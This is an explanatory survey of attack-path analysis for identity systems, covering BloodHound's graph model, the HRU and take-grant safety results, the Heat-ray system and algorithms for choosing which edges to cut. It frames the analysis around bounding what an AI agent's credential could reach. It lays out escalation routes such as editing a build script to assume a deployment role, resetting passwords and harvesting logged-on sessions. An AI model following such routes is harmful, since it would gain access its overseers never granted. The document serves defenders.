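# Automated analysis of what a credential can reach in directories and cloud identity systems

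## Permissions, authority and the question of what a credential can reach

Access control determines which users and programs may perform which operations on a computer system. Large organisations manage it through central identity systems with thousands of accounts, groups, roles and applications. Administrators usually grant permissions one at a time, but the permissions combine. For example, an account that may reset a colleague's password can log in as that colleague and do everything the colleague may do, although nobody decided to allow it. Researchers and security firms have built programs that find such combinations automatically. These programs have a new use now that organisations give accounts to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action. Anyone who gives an agent a password or key would want to know beforehand the most the agent could do with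 it.

Take a small company that lets an AI agent maintain its software. Five identities matter.

| Identity | What it may do now |
|---|---|
| The agent's account | Read the code, edit the build script, start a build |
| The build service | Run the build script, take on the deployment role |
| The deployment role | Create and replace servers, change the policies of every role |
| The reporting role | Read customer records |
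| The administrator role | Everything in the company's cloud account |

The agent may do three things, and none of them gives it access to customer data. But the build service runs whatever the script contains, so by editing the script the agent can make the service run any command it chooses, including one that takes on the deployment role. With that role, the agent can add itself to the list of identities that may use the reporting role, then use that role to read the customer records. It can do the same with the administrator role and then do anything, including create a new credential that still works after somebody revokes the first one. The company's configuration allows every step, so none requires a software flaw.

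In 2025 attackers followed nearly this route through a real company. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how malicious code in a popular software package stole a developer's access token for the code-hosting service GitHub. The attackers used the token to enter the company's repositories, ran their own build pipelines to extract a service account's credentials, and used the trust between GitHub and Amazon's cloud to obtain temporary credentials for a deployment role. That role could create other roles, and less than 72 hours after the first theft the attackers used it to create one with full administrator permissions. They then copied data out and shut down production servers and databases. The attackers were people, but the same steps would have worked for any person or program that held the token.

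A *principal* is any identity a system can grant permissions to: a user, group, computer, role, application or agent. A *credential* is a password, key, token or certificate that lets its holder act as a principal. A *permission* is an operation the system would allow a principal to perform now. The right-hand column of the table lists permissions. *Authority* is everything a principal could eventually bring about, by itself or through others, including by changing permissions. *Privilege escalation* is using the permissions one holds to obtain permissions one was never given.

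Analysts model the steps as a graph. An *edge* represents a way for control of one principal or resource to give control of another, and an *attack path* is a sequence of edges from a starting principal to a target. The *reachable set* of a credential is every principal and permission its holder can reach by following edges. Computing it is simple in principle. The procedure starts with the credential's own principal, adds every principal that an edge leads to from one already in the set, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The order in which it adds principals doesn't matter as long as gaining one never makes the holder lose another. Starting from the agent's account, the procedure adds the build service, then the deployment role, then the two remaining roles, and stops with all five principals.

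### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from work on object capabilities, a design for programming languages and operating systems in which a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to that object. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, explains it with two users and a password file. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. His authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior, so even a complete list of permissions is not enough to determine what he can cause to happen.

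In *Permity*, a mailing list post, Nicol (2026) proposed merging the words "permission" and "authority" into one. The computer scientist Alan Karp objected, using a web server as an example. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but any visitor can request the page, and the server will send back the file's contents. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a good place for secrets. Karp added that a principal's authority changes when the service it calls starts to behave differently, even if the principal's permissions stay the same.

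In the build example, too, if the company withdraws the agent's permission to start builds, the agent loses one of its three permissions but almost none of its authority, because the altered script runs the next time any colleague starts a build.

This matters for the principle of least privilege, the usual advice that a program should get only the access its task requires. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, point out that the principle could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. They complain that ordinary operating systems run even a card game with all of its user's authority, so the game could read and sell the user's email without breaking a rule. The agent in the table needs all three of its permissions to do its job, so it would pass a review for least permission but fail one for least authority.

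Authority is also much harder to calculate. What Bob will eventually be able to do depends on what every program between him and the file will do, and nobody can predict that in general. Miller therefore places the quantity one wants inside larger sets that one can compute:

$$CP \subseteq EP \subseteq EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA$$

$CP$ stands for a principal's current permissions, $EP$ for the permissions it eventually gains and $EA$ for its eventual authority. $TA$ is a bound on $EA$ that uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program passes along whatever it can. $BA$ is a tighter bound that accounts for how some trusted programs behave. An operation outside either bound is also outside $EA$, so the analyst can reliably rule it out. An operation inside both bounds may or may not be within $EA$. Miller calls $TA$ easy to compute but warns that it is often too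 large to be useful, because an analyst who relies on it will reject many harmless arrangements. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these notions formally in a small object-oriented language.

Attack graphs make a similar assumption, that a principal does whatever an attacker wants once the attacker controls it. They can still leave out authority of Karp's kind. A visitor to the web server receives the contents of the file without ever controlling the server, so a graph whose edges all represent control has no edge between the visitor and the server.

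### Directories and cloud identity systems

Most of the analysis tools cover enterprise directories or cloud identity systems. An enterprise directory records an organisation's people and machines. Microsoft's Active Directory, the usual choice for networks of Windows computers, keeps an entry for each user, group and computer. Each entry lists who may do what to it, such as reset a user's password or add members to a group. Many edges follow directly from those lists. Others arise from how the network is run, since whoever administers a computer can often obtain the credentials of people who log in there. Entra ID, Microsoft's directory for cloud services, gives each organisation a separate instance, called a tenant, and includes applications that hold their own permissions. BloodHound, the best-known tool for directories, stores this information as a graph and searches it for attack paths.

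Cloud identity and access management controls what principals can do inside a rented computing platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Principals include users, groups, roles and running services, and documents called policies list the permissions that each one has. A role has no fixed owner. A principal with the right permission can request to take on the role's permissions temporarily, which is known as *role assumption*. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) reconstructs the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One as two such steps. The attacker controlled a virtual machine that ran under one role, and that role could assume a second one with access to stored files. The breach exposed over 100 million customer records. Even a single request can be hard to judge, because policies mix grants, denials and conditions. Some tools use an SMT solver for this, a program that decides whether any values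 of the unknowns make a logical formula true.

Many edges work alike in directories and cloud identity systems, though the two look different to an administrator. Hu and Khurshid found five ways to gain permissions in AWS. A principal can request them outright, have another service request them, inherit them by joining a group or taking on a role, run code as a principal that has them, or create or reset that principal's credentials. The password reset in a directory is an example of the last method. The agent in the build example first runs code as another principal, then takes on a role, then changes a policy.

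A permission is easy to misjudge in isolation. After the 2025 breach, Google Cloud advised that a deployment account which only updates existing infrastructure should have permission to update stacks (bundles of cloud resources managed as a unit) but not to create them. Hu and Khurshid list that same update permission as a means of escalation, because an update can change the role under which an existing program runs. Both are probably right. Permission to update is narrower than permission to create, but the permission alone doesn't show how much narrower, because that depends on which roles an update can assign.

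### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described the general form of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They modelled a computer system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a process) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that did not have it. If so, the system can *leak* the right. For a credential, the question is whether a given right can ever leak to the credential's principal.

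Harrison and colleagues said that before asking the question, the analyst should remove from the table every subject who could hand over the right but is trusted not to. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, since the owner of a file can always give access away. The same condition applies to agents, and in the build example it means leaving out the human administrators. This is a fairly strong assumption about behaviour, because a trustworthy administrator might still approve a harmful change that an agent had described as routine.

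Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system, but they stressed that algorithms could still exist for particular systems or restricted classes. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) published one the same year in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They observed that simple protection operations can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to miss, and they studied one fixed set of rules, the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the model's four rules: a subject may take rights from another vertex of the graph, grant it rights, create a new vertex, or remove rights. Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right can spread to a given subject. Practical tools for directories and clouds also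 use a fixed set of rules. TAC, which Hu and Khurshid built for AWS, uses 219 rule templates that they wrote by hand after reviewing more than 14,000 AWS operations.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and two kinds of error

A fixed set of rules makes the reachable set computable, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the rules match the real system. Let $A$ be the credential's true authority and $R$ the computed reachable set. If every modelled edge is real, and using one edge never closes another, then $R \subseteq A$, and $R$ is a *lower bound* on what the holder can do. If no real edge is missing, then $A \subseteq R$, and $R$ is an *upper bound*. Neither condition implies the other, and a tool may well fail both.

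A *false positive* is a path that a tool reports but that does not work. Suppose the company's repository accepts a change to the build script only after a second person approves it. A tool that ignores this rule will draw an edge from the agent's account to the build service, but the agent cannot use that edge alone. A *false negative* is a real attack path that a tool does not report. Google Cloud describes a second intrusion from 2025, at a cryptocurrency organisation, in which the attackers found database passwords in the settings of a running program. They used the passwords to alter customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars. Such a password creates an edge from the program to the database that appears in no policy, so a tool that reads only policies will miss it.

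Tools often guard against one of these errors more carefully than the other. TAC reports an escalation only after finding a concrete sequence of permissions that produces it, which Hu and Khurshid say rules out false positives by construction. Its output is therefore a lower bound, at least where the templates describe AWS correctly. If TAC reports nothing, that means only that its 219 templates yield no path. Those templates cover far more than earlier tools did, and in configurations from real enterprises TAC found escalations that all three publicly available detectors in the comparison had missed.

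A lower bound is useful to a security team that wants to close attack paths, because the team can fix each path reported. A missed path leaves the team no worse off than before, unless it assumes the list is complete. Somebody deciding whether to give a credential to an AI agent needs an upper bound, because they need to know what the agent cannot reach. A tool that finds nearly all the edges can still greatly underestimate what the agent can reach. For example, omitting the single edge from the build service to the deployment role reduces the agent's computed reachable set from five principals to two and excludes the customer records.

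"Everything in the tenant" is always an upper bound on what a credential can reach, but using it would rule out giving an agent any credential. A useful bound has to include every real edge and still be small enough to permit some grants. Whether an analyst can find one depends on how much of the agent's surroundings they can model or close off.

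## How directory attack graphs are built and searched

BloodHound began as a tool for penetration testers, who break into company networks at the company's request. Its creators, Andy Robbins, Will Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar, did this work and kept repeating one procedure in Active Directory networks. They would gain an account, find a computer it administered, take the credentials of whoever was logged on there, and start again from the new account. In *Episode 13* (2026), a SpecterOps podcast for the tool's tenth anniversary, Schroeder recalled spending days or weeks on chains of eight or ten steps. Microsoft researchers had named this pattern an *identity snowball attack* in a 2009 paper on a system called Heat-ray. In *BloodHound*, a 2017 conference talk, Robbins credited that paper and a control-path tool for Active Directory from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency,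 which helped the three design their graph.

Robbins's first attempt was a script that ran a standard shortest-path algorithm over the collected data, but it needed gigabytes of memory for a network of 1,000 computers. A friend pointed out that graph software already solved this problem, so the three moved the data into the graph database Neo4j and presented the result at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2016. A year later, Robbins said that work that used to take two and a half weeks now took an hour. The security company SpecterOps now maintains a free Community edition of the tool and sells an Enterprise edition to defenders.

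### Nodes and edges

The first version had three types of node (users, groups and computers) and three types of edge. A user or group could belong to a group or administer a computer, and a computer could hold a user's session. Every edge runs one way, and Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, says its direction must match the direction of access or attack. A membership edge therefore runs from the user to the group, because members gain the group's privileges but the group gains no control over its members. A session edge runs from the computer to the user, even though the user logged on to the computer, because whoever controls the computer can take the tokens that Windows keeps for logged-on users and use them to act as those users.

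Edges in an attack graph must chain together, so each one must give an attacker enough control of the end node to use that node's own outgoing edges. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* calls such edges *traversable*. Resetting Bob's password qualifies, but reading one of his files does not. The graph therefore shows which principals a credential can come to control. To find out what data the credential could expose, an analyst must look up separately what each of those principals can read.

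SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the model had grown to over 30 types of node and more than 130 types of edge, though there are still only a few main families. In the table, a *domain* is one administrative unit of Active Directory, and its *domain controllers* are the servers that run it.

| Edge family | From | To | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
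| Group membership | Member | Group | The group's privileges |
| Administrator rights | User or group | Computer | Control of the machine |
| Session | Computer | Logged-on user | The user's credentials |
| Rights to alter an object | Holder of the right | User, group or computer | A new password, a new group member or new permissions |
| Delegation | Service account | Computer | Access to the computer in another user's name |
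| Replication rights | Holder of the rights | Domain | The stored secrets of every account |

Delegation lets a service pass on its users' requests, as when a web server fetches a file for a visitor. Domain controllers use replication to copy password data among themselves. An account that is allowed to request such a copy can obtain everyone's credentials without compromising any other machine.

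Rights to alter objects are the easiest to overlook in an ordinary access review, which tends to list broad categories. SpecterOps gives the example of an account that has no general right to modify a colleague's entry but can write the attribute that holds login keys. Whoever controls the account can add a new key and log in as the colleague. Group membership causes trouble by being so broad. SpecterOps' consultants have found networks where the group containing every user was also in the Administrators group of every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used the access.

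Robbins stresses that BloodHound's graph models only the outcome of an authorization decision. It has no node for an object's permission list or for the Windows component that checks that list. If a group has full control of a user, BloodHound draws one edge from the group to the user.

A directory of six nodes can show how an attack graph works. In this example, a company gives an AI agent an account to answer support tickets, and the account belongs to the Service Desk group. Bea is a technician. Dan is a domain administrator who has logged on to a workstation to fix something.

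| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | Member of | Service Desk |
| Service Desk | May reset the password of | Bea |
| Service Desk | Administers | Workstation |
| Bea | Administers | Workstation |
| Workstation | Holds a session of | Dan |
| Dan | Member of | Domain Admins |

### Collecting the data

A program called SharpHound gathers the data for the graph, and how much it can collect depends on the account that runs it. SpecterOps' *SharpHound Data Collection and Permissions* explains that, by default, any account that can log in to the domain can read nearly all of the directory's own contents. These include users, groups, computers, group memberships, the permissions on each object, the trust relationships between domains, and nearly all the data about certificate services. An attacker or an AI agent would therefore need only one ordinary account to build much of the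 graph.

Facts stored on individual computers are harder to get. Since Windows 10 version 1607 and Windows Server 2016, remotely listing the members of a machine's local groups has by default required administrator rights on that machine. Listing its logged-on users also requires administrator rights, although on servers members of Print Operators, a less privileged group, can do it too. Only local administrators can read the rights that each machine assigns to particular users, and SpecterOps knows of no way to delegate this access. In 2017 Robbins told an audience that any user in the domain could collect everything BloodHound used, but that is no longer true.

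In the six-node directory, a scan from an ordinary account would find the two memberships and the Service Desk's right to reset Bea's password. It would miss Dan's session and, assuming the administrator rights are set on the workstation itself, both administrator edges. The agent's computed reachable set would then contain only its own account, the Service Desk and Bea, and Dan would appear to be out of reach. To get a usable answer, a defender has to give the collector more access. That creates a risk, because an account that administers every computer can reach nearly everyone. SpecterOps advises against making the collector a domain administrator and recommends granting the specific rights it needs where Windows permits it.

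Session data goes out of date fastest. According to BloodHound's older documentation, memberships and permissions rarely change during a test lasting weeks, so collecting them once is enough, but users, especially privileged ones, log on and off different machines all day. SharpHound can therefore repeat the session scan in a loop. SpecterOps warns in *HasSession*, its reference entry for the session edge, that the user may have logged off by the time an attacker reaches the computer, but adds that people tend to return to the same machines.

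For that reason the Enterprise edition keeps a session edge even when the next scan does not find the session. SpecterOps' *Data Reconciliation and Retention* describes these edges as indicating patterns of behaviour. By default they expire three days after the session was last seen, while other data expires after seven. Three days is a short window for measuring eventual authority. An administrator who logs on to a server once a month to install updates would have a session edge for about three days in thirty, but an intruder, or an agent that runs all year, could wait for the next logon. To get an upper bound, an analyst would have to draw an edge to every user who might ever log on to the machine, and many of those edges would never matter in practice.

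### Edges that combine several facts

Some attacks need two or more permissions at once. A plain path search cannot represent this requirement because it follows each edge out of a node separately. BloodHound handles these attacks in a stage called post-processing, which runs after collection and before any search. The collected permissions enter the graph as *non-traversable* edges, which the search ignores. Post-processing finds combinations of these edges that make an attack possible and adds a traversable edge for each combination.

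Replication is the standard example. Copying the domain's secrets takes two separate permissions, which BloodHound calls GetChanges and GetChangesAll. Neither is any use for the purpose alone. For a principal $p$ and a domain $d$, the rule is

$$\text{GetChanges}(p,d) \land \text{GetChangesAll}(p,d) \Rightarrow \text{DCSync}(p,d)$$

where DCSync is the traversable edge that the search may follow.

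The rule for certificates is much longer. In many companies, a certificate authority issues digital certificates that people can log in with, using templates that set the terms. If a template lets requesters choose the name on the certificate, someone might obtain one in an administrator's name. Robbins lists the other conditions. The requester must have the right to enrol with both the template and the authority, perhaps through several layers of groups. The template must not require a manager's approval or additional signatures, and its certificates must be valid for logging in. The authority must offer the template, and the domain must trust the authority for logins through a chain of authorities that ends at a trusted root.

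When all these conditions hold, BloodHound draws a single edge from the requester to the domain. Drawing an edge to every user the requester could impersonate would be equally correct, but could add millions of edges. A defender can open the edge in the interface to see the facts it was derived from, since the edge alone doesn't show which template to fix.

Post-processing looks only for principals that already hold the whole combination, so it can miss attacks that acquire the permissions in steps. Suppose one group has GetChanges, another has GetChangesAll, and an account can add members to both. The account could add itself to the two groups and then copy the domain's secrets. But no principal holds both permissions at the time of the scan, so under the rule as SpecterOps describes it, post-processing would add no DCSync edge and the search would find no path. A program that reapplied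 the rules each time the attacker gained new access would find the attack.

The accuracy of the rules also depends on what SharpHound can read. Earlier versions of BloodHound inferred that a user could open a remote desktop session on a computer if the user belonged to one local group. Windows also requires a separate right, and BloodHound now checks both, but that right is among the data that only a local administrator can read.

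SpecterOps says it works to keep false positives out of the graph. It recently redesigned the edges for trusts between domains because the old ones let the search cross any trust. Most trusts between separate forests (sets of domains that share a common administration) let users prove who they are but don't give them control of anything. The model still makes deliberate simplifications that can produce paths that fail. It leaves out firewalls, because SharpHound cannot collect their rules, and permission entries that deny access. Robbins defends both choices by citing experience with hundreds of networks, where internal barriers were generally lacking and deny entries were extremely rare.

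These simplifications only add edges, so they are harmless for somebody who needs an upper bound. But when the collector can't read some of the data, the graph usually lacks edges it should have. The finished graph is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what a credential can do, even though each of its rules is quite precise.

### Searching the graph

BloodHound looks for the path with the fewest edges. The textbook method, breadth-first search, adds everything one step from the start to the reachable set, then everything two steps away, and so on. In the six-node directory, a search from the agent's account proceeds as follows.

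| Steps from the start | Newly reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agent's account |
| 1 | Service Desk |
| 2 | Bea, workstation |
| 3 | Dan |
| 4 | Domain Admins |

If the search records which node led to each new one, tracing those records back from Domain Admins gives the shortest path, which runs from the agent's account through the Service Desk, the workstation and Dan to Domain Admins. All six nodes are reachable. Real paths are often longer. hackndo's tutorial *BloodHound* shows a real network where even the shortest path from an ordinary user to Domain Admins has many steps.

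Defenders usually search backward from *Tier Zero*, the set of accounts and systems whose control gives control of the whole directory, such as domain administrators and domain controllers. To find out who can reach it, a program can reverse every edge and run one breadth-first search from all the Tier Zero nodes together. SpecterOps calls the result *exposure* and expresses it as a count or percentage of the directory's principals. In the example, Tier Zero is Dan and Domain Admins. The reversed search reaches the workstation first, then Bea and the Service Desk, then the agent's account, so all four other principals have a path to Tier Zero.

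Removing the Service Desk's administrator rights on the workstation breaks the shortest path, but the agent can still reset Bea's password and use her administrator rights instead. The route to Domain Admins grows from four steps to five, and the reachable set stays the same. Removing Dan's session, however, shrinks the agent's reachable set to four nodes (its own account, the Service Desk, Bea and the workstation) and leaves nobody outside Tier Zero with a path into Tier Zero. If Dan only logs off, the edge will return the next time he logs on to the workstation, so the company has to stop domain administrators from logging on to workstations.

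Either search is cheap. Breadth-first search examines each node and each edge at most once, so for a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges the time grows as

$$O(V + E)$$

Cyber Defense Magazine's *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths* puts the average Active Directory domain or Azure tenant at 130,000 nodes and 3.5 million edges. One search would examine about 3.6 million nodes and edges, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Computing the reachable set of every node separately would take up to 130,000 such searches, or roughly 470 billion steps. That is heavy but feasible, and judging one agent's credential doesn't require it.

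Listing all the paths is harder because their number can grow far faster than the graph itself. SpecterOps illustrates this with cities that each have a road to every other city. The number of routes that visit each city once is 6 for three cities, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Large counts of "attack paths" in security reports reflect this growth and are a poor measure of how many accounts are at risk. For a credential, the reachable set is a better measure, and it can be found without listing the paths.

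A credential that can reach Tier Zero can reach everything else in the directory, so a forward search is more informative for credentials that cannot. These may still reach the payroll system or the source code. The Enterprise edition lets an organisation mark such assets as *privilege zones* and find out who can reach them.

### From Active Directory to other systems

BloodHound later added support for Entra ID and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A second collector, AzureHound, reads the data and needs a directory-reading role in the tenant, according to the reseller Quest. Unlike Active Directory, which uses permission lists, Entra ID uses roles that contain the permissions, and each role assignment has a scope, which may be the whole tenant or a single application. Post-processing combines the role, the scope and the target's place in the tenant into one edge.

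At first, no edge connected the Entra ID part of the graph to the Active Directory part. SpecterOps then added two edge types for people whose accounts an organisation synchronises between the two directories, so that the password for one account also works for the other. Directories that had shown no path to Domain Admins now showed many. Some paths went from Active Directory up to Entra ID and back down into a separate forest. The earlier graphs had understated what an account could reach, so the new paths did not mean that the networks had become less secure.

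In July 2025 SpecterOps let users extend the model with their own types of node and edge. Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management* describes the new feature, OpenGraph, which accepts data from other systems such as GitHub, the data platform Snowflake and Microsoft's SQL Server. Robbins says a new model must give every node an identifier that is unique everywhere, which rules out usernames and email addresses, and must not reuse existing names for its new types. Its edges must also form paths of more than one step, since otherwise an ordinary database would do the job better. BloodHound can check the format of such a model, but whether its edges are real and complete depends on its designer.

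Coverage has grown quickly since then. In March 2026 SpecterOps (2026) announced extensions for GitHub, the login service Okta and Mac computers. Its documentation for the GitHub extension includes an edge from a code repository to a cloud role that the repository can assume. The 2025 attackers used this kind of edge to get from stolen GitHub access to a deployment role in Amazon's cloud, and a graph of the directory alone could not have contained it. SpecterOps' *Release Notes* (2026) record further work on GitHub through the autumn, including the build machines that run a repository's code and the secrets available to them. A release on 16 November brought the Marketplace, a catalogue of extensions, to the Community edition and added more certificate attacks.

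In July 2026 SpecterOps (2026) added AWS and Entra Agent ID to the Enterprise edition. Entra Agent ID, then still in preview, is Microsoft's scheme for giving AI agents their own identities. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) describes a structural risk in the scheme. Agent identities are created under a shared blueprint, and whoever takes over the blueprint may gain every identity under it. Two agents with separate, modest permissions could therefore be exposed through the same node. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound*, notes that the graph can also include the administrative permissions and delegated identities around an agent, where indirect routes to privileged access would arise.

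### How many accounts can reach Tier Zero

Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, which sells software that finds and closes attack paths, wrote in Cyber Defense Magazine that on average more than 70% of the users in an Active Directory domain have at least one path to Tier Zero, a widely cited figure. Atkinson also wrote that every environment has such a path, and that badly configured certificate services alone let over 50% of users take over the enterprise in one attack.

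The article gives no sample size, dates or method for the 70%. Elsewhere it mentions an analysis of 2 billion edges, which would cover about 570 directories at its average of 3.5 million edges each, but it does not link the 70% to that analysis. It also does not describe how the organisations were chosen. They may well be SpecterOps' customers, whose directories could be worse than most companies' or simply larger.

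No independent measurement seems to support the 70% figure. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis (Ngo, 2026), repeats it but takes it from Atkinson. Ngo also cites a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed. That survey comes from outside SpecterOps, but it can't confirm or refute the 70% because it counts networks instead of accounts, and testers can also exploit software flaws that BloodHound doesn't model.

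The claim that every environment has a path is best read as describing networks that no one has cleaned up yet. SpecterOps itself reports that, about six months after the product's launch, one customer had eliminated every path to Tier Zero that the tool could find. It also reports that customers often cut their exposure by over 30% in the first month.

Atkinson's figure of 70% may be too high, because the seller has an interest in a high number, or too low, because it counts only paths made of edges that the tool already modelled and the collector could detect. Even if the true share were half that, about one account in three would lead to control of the whole directory, and a company that gave an AI agent an existing employee's account without checking what it could reach would be taking a considerable risk.

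## Choosing which permissions to remove from a directory attack graph

Defenders close attack paths by removing edges, usually by revoking a permission or stopping an administrator from logging on to a particular machine. A large directory has far more paths than anyone can review, and before each removal somebody has to check that no one needs the access. Defenders therefore have to choose which few edges to remove.

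Formally, let $S$ be the entry nodes, meaning the accounts or machines where an attacker might start, and let $t$ be the target, usually all of Tier Zero merged into one node. The defender may remove at most $k$ edges from a set $E_b$ of removable ones. The best choice is the set $B$ that leaves the fewest entry nodes with a path to the target:

$$\min_{B \subseteq E_b,\ |B| \le k} \ \bigl|\{\, s \in S : s \text{ can still reach } t \text{ without using } B \,\}\bigr|$$

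Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, instead minimise the attacker's average chance of success. They assume the attacker takes the shortest remaining path and each step works 95% of the time, so a path of $x$ edges succeeds with probability $0.95^x$. Lengthening a path then counts as progress even if the path stays open. The gain is small, since going from four steps to five lowers the chance from 81% to 77%. An intruder or agent that can retry failed steps is almost as likely to succeed on the longer path. The number of entry nodes that still have a path is the better measure for bounding authority.

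### Choke points and a cut worked by hand

Commercial tools mostly rank edges one at a time. SpecterOps uses the term *choke points* for edges where many paths to Tier Zero converge. Ngo, drawing on the company's patent, explains that the score of an edge leading towards Tier Zero is the number of nodes that can reach its start. Two free tools, GoodHound and PlumHound, count the shortest paths that cross each edge. These rankings can mislead when an attacker has two ways to make the same step.

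Suppose a company's Service Desk group has four members, one of them an AI agent's account, and its Contractors group has two. Service Desk administers Server 1 and Server 2, and Contractors administers only Server 2. The target is a domain administrator who must log on to both servers, so the two session edges cannot be removed. At the start, all six members can reach the target.

| Edge removed on its own | Choke-point score (counting the start node) | Members who can still reach the target |
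|---|---|---|
| One Service Desk membership | 1 | 5 |
| Service Desk to Server 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Service Desk to Server 2 | 5 | 6 |
| One Contractors membership | 1 | 5 |
| Contractors to Server 2 | 3 | 4 |

The two edges from Service Desk are the busiest removable ones, but removing only one of them achieves nothing, because the group's members can still reach the other server. The best single edge to remove is the one from Contractors to Server 2.

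With two removals, the best choice is to remove both Service Desk edges, which leaves only the two contractors with a path. An administrator who had already removed the best single edge could do no better than removing one Service Desk membership next, which leaves three with a path. The best pair does not contain the best single edge, so picking the most useful edge at each step (a *greedy* method) can miss the best set. The choke-point ranking happens to find the best pair here, but it gets the single removal wrong.

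### Heat-ray

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a system that searches for good sets of edges to remove and asks administrators which of those edges they can give up. The system has no fixed target, because its designers thought losing thousands of ordinary desktops would be unacceptable even if the most valuable servers survived. It looks for a *sparse cut*, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. Finding the best cut would take too long, so Heat-ray traces shortest paths around a sample of nodes and uses the number of paths that cross an edge $e$ as the benefit $b(e)$ of cutting it.

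Each edge also has a cost $c(e)$, which stands for how much its removal would disrupt people's work. All costs start at 1. In each round an administrator sees 900 proposals, which may be single edges or groups of edges, and can mark each one "should be cut", "should be kept" or leave it without an opinion. Heat-ray infers that a kept edge must cost more than its benefit and a cut edge less. It models the cost as

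$$c(e) = w \cdot f_e + w_0$$

where $f_e$ lists 12 simple counts, such as how many accounts, groups and machines point to each end of the edge. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of examples, chooses the weights $w$ and $w_0$ so that $b(e) - c(e)$ is at least 1 for cut edges and at most $-1$ for kept ones, as far as possible. The new weights then give a cost to every edge in the graph, including the millions that nobody has looked at. Since the counts describe only the shape of the graph, Heat-ray has no information about what a permission is for, and it misjudged about 20% of the labelled edges held back for testing.

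Dunagan and colleagues tested it on 8.5 days of data from a real organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. At first, an attacker controlling any one of 981 of these machines could compromise over 1,000 others. One round of changes reduced that number to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41, a 96% drop. The first round consisted of nine removals of administrator rights from large groups and 69 changes to automated scripts. All ten rounds took less than three hours, and 1,745 of the 9,000 proposed changes were acceptable.

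Simpler rules did much worse with a similar number of proposals. Removing administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines left 503 dangerous starting points. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776, and doing both left 240.

The 96% reduction is in the modelled graph. The researchers judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines developed with the organisation's administrators, and then recomputed what an attacker could reach. The threshold also matters, because a machine that leads to 900 others no longer counts as dangerous. That may be acceptable for containing an outbreak, but someone choosing a credential for an agent would want to know what those 900 machines are.

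### Why the best choice is hard to compute

If the budget is large enough to cut off every entry node, the smallest set of removals that does so is a *minimum cut*, which standard algorithms find quickly even in large graphs. A single agent's credential is a favourable case because there is only one entry node, so finding the fewest removals that separate it from Tier Zero is a minimum-cut problem. In the example, removing the agent from Service Desk is enough. If the agent needs its membership, the company must instead remove both of the group's server rights.

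The choice becomes difficult when there are many entry nodes and the budget is too small to cut them all off. A graph with 18,795 edges has about $10^{36}$ sets of ten edges, and the example shows why one can't judge edges separately. Ngo classes minimising the number of nodes that can reach Tier Zero as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the graph's size. Guo and colleagues proved that their own version remains hard even if all attack paths are short. Even short paths combined with a small budget are not enough to allow a fast algorithm.

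Although the problem is hard in general, it may still be solved quickly on directory graphs. Permissions tend to follow the organisation chart, so the graph resembles a tree with some extra edges for exceptions, such as a personnel officer who needs a file on a marketing computer. Attack paths tend to be short, and most nodes have at most one outgoing edge that helps an attacker, so the attacker has few choices to make. *Fixed-parameter algorithms* exploit such features. Their running time may grow exponentially with a few quantities that are small in these graphs, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

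One of these algorithms takes an entry node and its shortest path to the target. Either the defender blocks an edge on that path, or the entry node's best path stays open and the algorithm can ignore that node. Trying every option takes time

$$O\!\left(l^{\,b}\binom{b+s-1}{b}\,n\right)$$

for $n$ nodes, $s$ entry nodes, a budget of $b$ edges and paths of at most $l$ edges. On a graph of 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, with five entry nodes and ten removals, it found the optimum in 5.5 seconds.

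*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) goes further by treating each stretch without a fork as one edge. Blocking a stretch twice gains nothing, so the defender needs to consider only one edge on each. This shrinks the problem enough for a standard integer-programming solver, which averaged at most 0.1 seconds in every setting. Another method, based on the graph's similarity to a tree, took over four hours to choose five removals on the largest graph. The table gives the attacker's chance of success from the best of 20 entry nodes.

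| Nodes | Edges | Optimal, 5 removals | Greedy, 5 removals | Optimal, 10 removals | Greedy, 10 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 48.0% | 52.1% | 26.3% | 49.9% |
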